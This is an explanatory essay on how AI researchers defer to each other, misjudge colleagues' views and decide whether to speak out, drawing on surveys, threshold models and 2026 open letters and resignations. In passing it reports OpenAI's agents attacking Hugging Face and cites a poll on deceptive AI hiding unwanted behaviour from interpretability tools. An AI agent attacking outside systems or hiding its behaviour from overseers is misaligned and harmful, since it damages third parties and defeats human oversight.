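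Suppose Priya estimates from her own analysis that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%. She trusts Omar as much as herself, and he says 20%, so her all-things-considered view is 12.5%. If she gives Lena only that figure, Lena might average it with Omar's and get 16.25%, which gives Omar three times as much weight as Priya. If Priya also mentions her original 5%, Lena can average the two independent impressions and get 12.5%.

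Advocates of this practice usually recommend acting on the all-things-considered view, because other people's opinions often contain useful information. They also want people to share their independent impressions so that the group doesn't lose the information in them. People without an independent impression can still help by saying whose forecast they are using, or that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model without checking its assumptions.

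Kokotajlo and his co-authors also publish "all-things-considered" forecasts, but they mostly use the term for a model's output after adjusting it for things the model leaves out. Halstead, for example, lowers the model's probability that AI will reach their coding milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. This shows how much he trusts the model, but not how far he has moved towards his co-authors' views.

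People in a community that admires independent impressions have a reason to say that theirs are independent, and many may not know that they are deferring. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, quotes one of them, Ole Jorgensen, as saying "there's probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring."

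### Can people tell an argument from an opinion?

A commenter on the original post described how people could defer without noticing. Someone says that AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons. The listener believes she is responding to the reasons, but she mainly uses them as an excuse to adopt the speaker's conclusion.

A researcher might hear that a shortage of training data will delay human-level AI until 2040, and start giving 2040 as her own estimate. She remembers the shortage but doesn't know how severe it is or whether companies could generate the missing data. If the speaker had said 2032 and given the same reason, she would now be saying 2032. The argument may have persuaded her that there will be a delay, but she is deferring entirely to the speaker on the date.

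The post's author replied that being persuaded by an argument isn't deference, and that nobody has to form an independent impression in isolation. That is correct as a definition, but the remedy also depends on people knowing whether they were persuaded or deferred, and the commenter doubted that most people can tell. People also hear only a selection of the arguments, since a speaker may leave out the best counterarguments, and a listener may have sought out that speaker because he was known for worrying about AI.

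A listener can partly check whether she is deferring to the speaker by asking herself what would change her forecast. If she understands the argument about data, she should be able to say how her forecast would change if companies found a cheap way to generate more data. A study could test for deference more directly by randomly splitting researchers into two groups and giving both the same argument, but telling only one group the speaker's date. If the argument mostly determines their forecasts, both groups should choose similar dates.

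Another commenter proposed asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and then asking again. Their answers could be compared with a formula that multiplies the two people's odds. This would be a strange standard for AI risk. Someone who starts at 5% and hears 20% would have to drop to about 1.3%, because the formula treats both figures as evidence against a catastrophe. It also assumes that the two people's evidence is independent, which is in doubt here.

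### How institutions could shape opinion

Experts' opinions also depend on who chooses to become an expert. In one survey of philosophers, 70% of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents. Religious people are probably more likely to choose the subject. Likewise, someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to go into AI safety.

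*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in 2024, is the main sociological study of how the community forms and maintains its views. The researchers began in 2022 by identifying the research, fellowships and organisations that the field's funders supported, then described what the money produced. They concentrated on four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

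The study argues that these activities reinforce each other. It uses the example of a hypothetical computer-science student who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people discuss it. Their discussions lead her to a career in AI, and she keeps reading the forums' research after she joins a company. At each stage, people who aren't convinced by the ideas can drop out, while those who stay meet more people who share them.

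Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, writes that a growing number of newcomers have no connection to effective altruism but still have to pass through institutions that its ideas have shaped. She asks whether those ideas could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other points of view, but does not claim to have shown that this has happened.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes some of these connections in more detail. Open Philanthropy, which has renamed itself Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on organisations and people working on advanced AI. A small circle of donors with similar views also funds much of the training for new safety researchers. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. To join the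 Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, people must first earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.)

Such institutions plausibly both attract people who are already worried and make them more worried. But neither Ahmed's study nor Transformer's article measured what newcomers believed before they arrived, so they cannot show how large each effect is. Starting from the funders could also make the field look more unified than it is, because this method is likely to miss people who work on safety without their money.

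Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Funders may have less control over researchers' interests than this suggests. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and research posted on LessWrong, found that interpretability received about 37 times more scientific attention than its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But grants are not the only funding, since AI companies also pay their own staff to do this research.

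*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes to reduce the community's reliance on trust and reputation by requiring researchers to document their work and share it publicly. That would help outsiders check experiments, but it would be less useful for assessing estimates of AI timelines and extinction risk, where much of the disagreement is about judgement and there may be no experiment to check.

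### Replies to the criticism

Some deference is unavoidable, because nobody can become an expert on neural networks, computer chips, economics and international politics all at once. A safety researcher who formed her own view on every question that affected her work would have little time left for the work itself. Close ties also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to assess someone he already knows than a stranger from the internet. But deferring to specialists only works if they have looked into the question and other people can find out when they are wrong.

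People who work on AI safety also disagree with each other a great deal. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven of the 17 experts accepted to some degree the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Five thought the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although concern about safety helped inspire all three. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Such open criticism suggests that these experts do not merely defer to the field's most famous thinkers.

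The interviews probably exaggerate the amount of disagreement, however. The interviewer looked for people with diverse opinions and asked them not to defer to anyone. Nobody from MIRI was available, so some of the most pessimistic views were missing. Everyone interviewed accepted at least to some extent that AI could be an existential risk, and a group can disagree strongly about strategy while rarely questioning the belief that brought its members together. Eight of the experts called the field too insular, and four thought its members did too little independent thinking.

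One reader thought most of Transformer's criticism was a few years out of date. The reader pointed out that organisations now recruit outside the effective altruism movement, including through LinkedIn advertisements, and that companies, governments, universities and start-ups all do safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* supports part of this, finding that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. But new institutions can still hire people from the old networks. Christiano, whom many forum users deferred to in 2022, later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

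The same criticisms apply to people who doubt that AI is an existential risk. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A student who joined a university department at that time could have absorbed her professors' scepticism without examining it, just as a student on LessWrong could have absorbed its users' alarm. Academic hiring and grant committees also favour some ideas over others. AI ethics researchers are often sceptical of extinction risk, and a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that their field and AI safety are largely closed off from each other.

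People can also react against an opinion because of who holds it. A commenter on the timelines post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that today's methods will not produce human-level AI. Some people who worry about AI might hear him say this and become more confident that human-level AI is close. That would make sense only if Marcus were wrong more often than chance, and showing this would take as much evidence as showing that he was usually right.

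## What researchers think their colleagues believe

A student may become sceptical about AI risk because she thinks her professors are, even if they aren't. She has to guess their views from what they say and do in front of her. Her guess is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe, and it can be wrong even if nobody lies.

Researchers' mistaken beliefs about their colleagues' views can partly come true. Suppose everyone in a laboratory privately puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% but thinks their colleagues put it at 2%. If each person gives equal weight to her own estimate and the one she attributes to the others, everyone moves to 6%. The laboratory's average has then moved halfway to 2%, even though nobody held that estimate.

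### How a majority can stay silent

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately thinks. In a familiar example, nobody asks a question after a confusing lecture. Each student stays quiet out of embarrassment but assumes the others are quiet because they understood.

Suppose 14 of the 20 researchers in a laboratory privately think that a planned launch is too risky, but 12 of them will object only if they expect at least half of their colleagues to agree. The other two object anyway, and the six who favour the launch say so. Anyone who judges by the eight who spoke will conclude that about a quarter of the team is worried. The 12 therefore stay silent, and concern about the launch continues to look like a minority view.

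Silence can have other causes, though. If ten researchers were worried, ten were not, and everyone knew it, they might have grown tired of arguing. If most had never thought about the launch's risks, they would be silent out of indifference. A survey can help tell these cases apart by asking people for their own view and for a guess at what share of their colleagues hold it. The guesses should be far from the truth under pluralistic ignorance, but could be fairly accurate when people disagree openly or don't care.

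Indifference is the hardest of the three to detect, because people with no opinion may make one up when surveyed. Unfamiliarity is also easy to mistake for indifference. Many of the experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* barely knew the main ideas in AI safety, yet most wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. A colleague who never mentions the subject may have read little about it and still think it matters.

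*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated pluralistic ignorance using AI models. In each group, 80% of the models privately opposed a policy, but they tended to conform when they discussed it. Afterwards, opponents based on GPT-4o-mini estimated private opposition at 66% on average, and those based on GPT-4o estimated it at 49%. A third model's average was 42%, but this conflicts with another figure in the paper, which shows almost none of that model's estimates below 50%. The simulation shows that conformity can produce such underestimates, but it does not measure how often researchers make them.

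### The 2022 survey of language researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, about their own beliefs and what they thought their colleagues believed. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

The team wanted the opinions of people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this condition, or about 5% of all the researchers who qualified. Americans made up 58% of these 327, compared with 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and 73% worked in universities. Many had heard about the survey on Twitter. The team gave $10 to charity for each response.

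Respondents read 32 statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral option, but they could answer that a question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough. At the end of each section, they guessed what percentage of the target group would agree at least weakly with each statement, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). To average the guesses, the team treated each as the midpoint of its range.

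The 2023 version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* gives these figures for the four largest gaps and for the statements closest to AI safety:

| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest gaps** | | |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
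| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| **Closest to safety** | | |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
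| Releasing a system that is easy to misuse is unethical | 57% | 59% |
| Governments should regulate NLP | 35% | 41% |

Researchers' estimates of how many colleagues agreed with the statements about AGI and catastrophe essentially matched the actual figures. With 327 respondents, the margin of error on the actual figures is about five percentage points, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. Researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues expected AI to transform society, but a person can expect that without being worried.

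An average guess can be accurate even when respondents don't know what their colleagues think. People who don't know may pick the middle range, which pulls the average towards 50%. All 32 average guesses fell between 35% and 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. This tendency alone could make the guess about AGI look accurate, because the true figure was near the middle. It could also explain much of the gap on scaling, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

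The guess about catastrophe is more impressive, because respondents correctly estimated that the people who considered such a catastrophe plausible were a sizeable minority, well below 50%.

An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. Across all the statements, respondents' guesses were typically off by almost 20 percentage points, although the wide answer ranges account for some of that. Those who felt completely confident did slightly worse than everyone else. On regulation, the average guess was only six points too low, but 31% of respondents chose the lowest range, 0–20%. A researcher who wants regulation but believes hardly anyone agrees may keep quiet, even if other people's overestimates offset her error in the average. A more direct test for pluralistic ignorance would check whether worried researchers underestimate how many others are worried.

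The wording makes the catastrophe figures hard to interpret. Some respondents said that all-out nuclear war was too high a bar and that they would have agreed with a weaker statement. Others disliked the suggestion that AI systems make decisions. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the survey team, adds that people imagined very different events, including AI errors that lead to weapons launches. One reader pointed out that "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and "not impossible" to another.

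Another reader of the post had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or to consider it potentially catastrophic. This is only one comment, but people who work on AI safety might underestimate how concerned the rest of the field is, even if the rest of the field does not make the same mistake.

The clearest signs of pluralistic ignorance concern the field's research habits. In the survey, 67% of respondents thought that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but on average they guessed that only 48% would. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be reluctant to say so publicly. Respondents also underestimated support for more interdisciplinary work. The average guess was 53%, but even among respondents in industry, 68% wanted more of it, so an excess of academics in the sample probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

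Mistaken beliefs about colleagues' opinions can affect what researchers work on. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. If that topic were AI safety, she would be changing her priorities to suit an opinion her reviewers might not hold.

### How far researchers think they differ from the typical researcher

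AI Impacts used an earlier and simpler measure of second-order beliefs in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). It asked some machine-learning researchers how much they disagreed with "the typical AI researcher" about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They could answer "a lot", "a moderate amount" or "not much".

*Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that when AI researchers were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, more than half chose "not much". Yet their forecasts varied widely. For example, the combined forecast was 30 years among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. Grace concludes that researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree.

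That is plausible, but the answers are weaker evidence than they look. "Not much" could mean five years to one person and twenty to another. Researchers' forecasts are also closer, on average, to the typical forecast than to each other. If forecasts followed a bell curve, researchers would be about 30% closer to the middle, on average, than to another random researcher. The question also covered only timing. The full questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, asked for respondents' own views on risk and the priority of safety research, but not how these compared with other researchers' views.

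The survey also asked what people who worry about AI misunderstand. Of the 74 researchers who described a misunderstanding, 13 said that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress, and 11 said that people expect AI to control or come into conflict with humans. Researchers who correct these misunderstandings in public may sound unconcerned even if they have worries of their own, which could lead researchers to underestimate how worried their colleagues are.

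Grace points out that it is hard to tell from public statements alone whether the researchers who speak up are a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

### Newer measures

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the company AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers. The researchers generally did not think that alignment research and work on making AI more capable were mutually exclusive, but they expected their community to think so. They also overestimated how much the community valued intelligence compared with qualities such as a strong work ethic. So people can misjudge a small group they belong to, even on questions central to its work. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* was surprised that the ratings in a companion survey of effective altruists were far more skewed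 than in other data on the same community.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts about digital minds, computer systems that might have experiences. Participants guessed their own expert group's median estimate of the chance that such systems will exist by 2040. Some groups guessed more accurately than others. The study notes that people who expect digital minds soon may have been more likely to take part, so a participant whose guess didn't match the survey result could still have been right about her profession. The same problem affects every comparison between researchers' guesses and survey results, including the one for NLP.

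Two sets of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 show why it would be useful to ask about second-order beliefs more often. The first, reported in CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, drew 1,444 votes on 15 questions but asked people only for their own opinions. Most voters (84%) thought deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine their internal workings, while a panel of 14 researchers was much more evenly split. A voter who assumed that specialists agreed with the forum would have misjudged the panel, though the panel was not representative of alignment researchers. The organisers wrote in *Community polls on alignment controversies II* that people they had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the community stood. One extra question per poll, asking voters what they thought others believed, would have shown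 whose intuitions were right.

None of these surveys focused on staff at the leading AI companies, where misjudging colleagues could matter most.

### What happens when people learn the truth

Americans greatly underestimate each other's support for climate policy. In a 2022 study of about 6,000 Americans, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found that 66–80% supported various major policies, but that people put the figure at only 37–43%. Several experiments on climate and other subjects have tested what happens when people learn that they were wrong about others:

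- **Climate donations.** Peter Andre and colleagues told Americans how many of their compatriots try to fight global warming, or think that people should. This raised the average donation to a climate charity by between $10 and $20, out of a possible $450. The effects were strongest among people who were sceptical about climate change.
- **Talking about climate change.** Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim found that worried students were more willing to discuss the subject once they learned that others shared their concern. The students had mainly feared losing other people's respect.
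- **Women's work in Saudi Arabia.** Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that 87% of a sample of young married men in Riyadh privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed. Learning the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%. Three to five months later, 16% of these men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the control group. The difference in actual employment was too small to be statistically significant.
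- **Student drinking.** Christine Schroeder and Deborah Prentice had first-year students at Princeton discuss how people overestimate their peers' comfort with heavy drinking. Four to six months later, these students reported about three drinks a week, compared with about five among students who had discussed how to make responsible decisions.

The last two experiments show that effects can last for months, but this may not be typical. In 2022, Bursztyn and David Yang reviewed 79 papers on misperceptions of others. They found that corrections generally changed people's beliefs about others and sometimes their behaviour, though researchers often measured the effects only immediately afterwards.

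Learning that others agree can also make people less likely to act. Before a protest march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their peers planned to attend. Students who then raised their estimate of the turnout became less likely to go, apparently because they thought their own attendance mattered less. A researcher who learns that many colleagues are worried about AI might likewise leave speaking up to them.

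### Why correction may work less well on AI researchers

Correcting researchers' beliefs about their colleagues can only work if those beliefs are wrong. In 2022, the NLP researchers' average guesses about their colleagues' views on AGI and catastrophe were nearly accurate. Bursztyn and Yang also found that people misjudge members of their own group less than they misjudge outsiders.

Learning what colleagues really believe may also discourage people. The Saudi men learned that they belonged to a large majority, but if the 2022 figure for catastrophe is roughly right, worried NLP researchers would have learned that they were in a minority. Those who had overestimated their support might then have become quieter. A message about the priority of safety research could be more encouraging, because most respondents to AI Impacts' recent surveys want society to prioritize it more.

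Specialists can look up surveys of their field, so some already know what their colleagues believe. They can also find reasons to doubt the results, as critics of the AI Impacts surveys did when they objected to the wording and the choice of respondents. A researcher who is used to judging evidence for herself may accept that 58% of her field holds a view but give the figure little weight.

However, people may not check the field's opinion even when they can. The NLP researchers could have asked around about scaling, but were still wrong by 30 points on average. A published survey is also a poor guide to the opinion of a particular team, which may matter more to someone deciding whether to object to a launch. A laboratory could poll its teams anonymously and show them the results, although in a team of five, a four-to-one result might make it easy to guess who disagreed.

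## Employers, open letters and the decision to speak

Even a researcher who knows exactly what her colleagues think may wait for some of them to speak first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this kind of waiting in 1978, with riots and strikes among his examples. He gave each person a threshold, the number of other people who must act before she will join them, which is 0 for someone willing to act alone.

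### How one person can change the outcome

In a hypothetical company, 100 employees are deciding whether to sign a public letter about safety. Each has a threshold, the number of signatures they need to see before they sign. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs first, which leads the employee with a threshold of 1 to sign, and so on until all 100 have signed.

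If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but nobody would follow, because all the others would want to see at least two signatures. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. An anonymous survey would show almost identical opinions in the two companies, yet one letter would have 100 signatures and the other would have one.

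If one outsider then signs the second letter, the two people with a threshold of 2 will join, and everyone else will follow. It would look as though the outsider had convinced 99 people, even though she might not have changed anyone's opinion about safety.

A researcher's threshold, meaning how many others must sign before she does, depends on more than how worried she is. A very worried researcher may have a high threshold because she has a mortgage, a work visa or a hostile manager. Another may wait because she takes other people's signatures as evidence that the letter is right, as in an informational cascade. The model covers both cases, so we cannot tell from the number of signatures which one is happening.

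People care about who has signed an open letter as well as how many have. Granovetter considered a version of his threshold model in which friends count for more than strangers, and in a laboratory the head of a team may have more influence than 50 people in another building. Organisers can get round high thresholds by collecting names privately and publishing them all at once. But people may still refuse if they expect few others to sign, so a letter that most staff support could fail because of pluralistic ignorance.

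Some AI company employees have used similar reasoning. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter calling for limits on military uses of AI. They accused the US government of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their reply: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

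Social pressure can also push employees to sign a letter once nearly all their colleagues have. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter supporting him. With so many names on the letter, refusing to sign was much more conspicuous than signing, and some of the last people to sign may have cared little about the dispute.

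### How employers affect what people say

An employer influences opinion in a laboratory partly by choosing whom to hire, and recruits can influence other employers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

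Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, likes this but sees a risk. Candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may name a practice that mattered little to them, and the rejected company would then overestimate how much researchers care about it.

Pay can make speaking out expensive. AI companies give their staff equity that "vests", or becomes theirs, only after they have stayed for a certain time. Someone who leaves in protest before then loses it, and someone who stays has a financial interest in the company's success. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, and his shares would have started to vest after six. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he mentioned this to show that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This makes his sincerity more credible.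 But a colleague with years of unvested shares would have more to lose, so his example is weak evidence of what it would take for her to leave.

Contracts can also keep people quiet. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. According to The Hill, six of the 13 signed anonymously, and the group asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk. Companies may have changed their terms since then.

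The norms of a team or company are harder to observe, and much of the evidence is anecdotal. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that many people there had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that people at Anthropic understood them well. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers speak cautiously to the press and express much more fear in private. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports both claims. If the second is true, a junior researcher who judges her superiors by their interviews will underestimate how worried they are. But both claims come from one person, who was trying to alarm people.

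Few surveys compare safety attitudes by type of employer. Severin Field's comparison of safety researchers with academics relied heavily on a single fellowship, and AI Impacts' sample probably has too few people from the leading companies for such a comparison.

### What researchers said they would refuse to do

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked machine-learning researchers how they would respond if their employer took on work they objected to. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) responded. It ran in September and October 2019, about a year after more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense.

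Respondents said whether they supported or opposed other researchers working on military uses of AI. Lethal autonomous weapons drew strong opposition from 58%, surveillance tools from 20% and logistics from 6%. Opponents then said what they would do if their own organisation decided to do such work. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project, 42% would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Of all researchers surveyed, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online.

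Researchers risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would resign. Their answers also depend on what they imagined their colleagues would do. A researcher who imagined half her department resigning with her might say yes, then stay when nobody else left. Measuring each researcher's threshold would have required asking how many colleagues would need to act first.

Autonomous weapons are also an unusually clear case, since someone can object to building them without having any opinion about extinction. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers in how openly they thought people should share their work, but that is a rather different subject. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had less-cited work, so the survey is a poor guide to senior staff at AI companies.

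In 2019, 68% of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues wanted AI safety to have higher priority. That is about the same share as in AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys and far more than in its 2016 survey, so most of the rise may have happened before ChatGPT and the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The comparison is rough because the 2016 and 2019 surveys defined safety differently.

### The July letter

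On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that these companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They added that each company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

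The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington* reports 1,134 signatures at launch, and the blogger and programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the launch-day list, which shows where the signers worked. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening, which Trask based on employee numbers from LinkedIn.

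| Employer | Signatures at launch | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The shares are very rough. Trask seems to have compared signers from all of Google with Google DeepMind's staff alone, which would make 1.9% too high. The signers also included recruiters and sales staff, so these are not shares of researchers. Still, Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's, which is too large a difference to come from errors in the LinkedIn data.

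The names at the top of the list included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

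The day after the launch, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the petition. So although employees signed as individuals, many were publicly agreeing with their own bosses.

### A resignation and an essay

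Coxon gave up much more by resigning on 8 September. He announced his resignation on X and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that can improve itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

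Coxon may have made it easier for Hubinger to say this, but he probably did not cause Hubinger's worry, since Hubinger already worked on safety. Both men had also signed the July letter. In September they spoke more bluntly, and Coxon gave up more.

Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He wrote that two things had convinced him over the previous few months: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's and coordinate with each other, and that governments cooperate internationally.

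Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right." The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also expressed support.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed, arguing that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to act safely, and that each can slow down by itself if it needs to. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) also quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as putting the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. Zuckerberg's position is hard to reconcile with the July letter, whose signers, including Meta's chief AI scientist, said that competition stops companies from slowing down alone.

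In November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken.

### Did people change their minds?

Many of the best-known people involved were already concerned about AI risk, so this sequence does not necessarily show new concern spreading through the industry. In 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk supported a call for a six-month pause in 2023, and Amodei has worked on AI risks since 2016. Victoria Krakovna, who was writing about AI researchers' views on risk in 2015, signed the July letter, as did the safety researchers Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah and Joe Carlsmith. Their signatures are not evidence that their estimates of the risk had changed.

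Amodei says he changed his mind, but mainly about what to do. He had long thought the risks were serious, and now thinks that investing in safety is not enough unless companies also slow down. He said an earlier pause would have made less sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world. Some other signers say that events surprised them. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock" even after three years of testing what AI can do. None of these signers gives a colleague's opinion as the reason, though colleagues may still have influenced them.

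Speaking out also became easier. Mowshowitz points out that people could sign the letter without supporting a slowdown now or endorsing any particular view of how bad things could get. Its organisers avoided words such as "pause" and did not mention extinction. Signers could remain anonymous, and those at Anthropic and OpenAI knew, at least after the launch, that their employer approved. By contrast, the 2024 letter on confidentiality criticised the companies directly and received 13 signatures.

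The signers' comments fit this explanation and show that people with quite different beliefs could sign the same text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

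But signing had drawbacks for some people. About 24% of the launch-day signers (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, even though the request was mild and the bosses at two of the companies approved. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers rather than trouble at work.

### Were the companies serving their own interests?

Several people questioned Amodei's motives, including the technology investor David Sacks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers saw the essay as marketing for the sale. Alberto also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up, in which case a coordinated slowdown might protect their lead. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Musk's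 company sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

Their employers' interests could explain the dissenters' position just as well. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need for rapid development, and Meta, which is trying to catch up, has reason to dislike an agreement that its leading rivals designed. So knowing that someone's position suits their employer does not help much in deciding which side is sincere.

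Some events don't fit this explanation well. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because that would be "ill-advised" given concerns about safety. Coxon gave up his equity. At Meta, 62 employees signed the July letter without any public support from their company, which suggests that pleasing their employer was not most signers' main reason. That motive may have mattered more at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed. But Anthropic also attracts people who already care about safety, so its high signing rate could come from whom it hires, pressure to follow its leaders, or both.

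### Were they all reacting to the same events?

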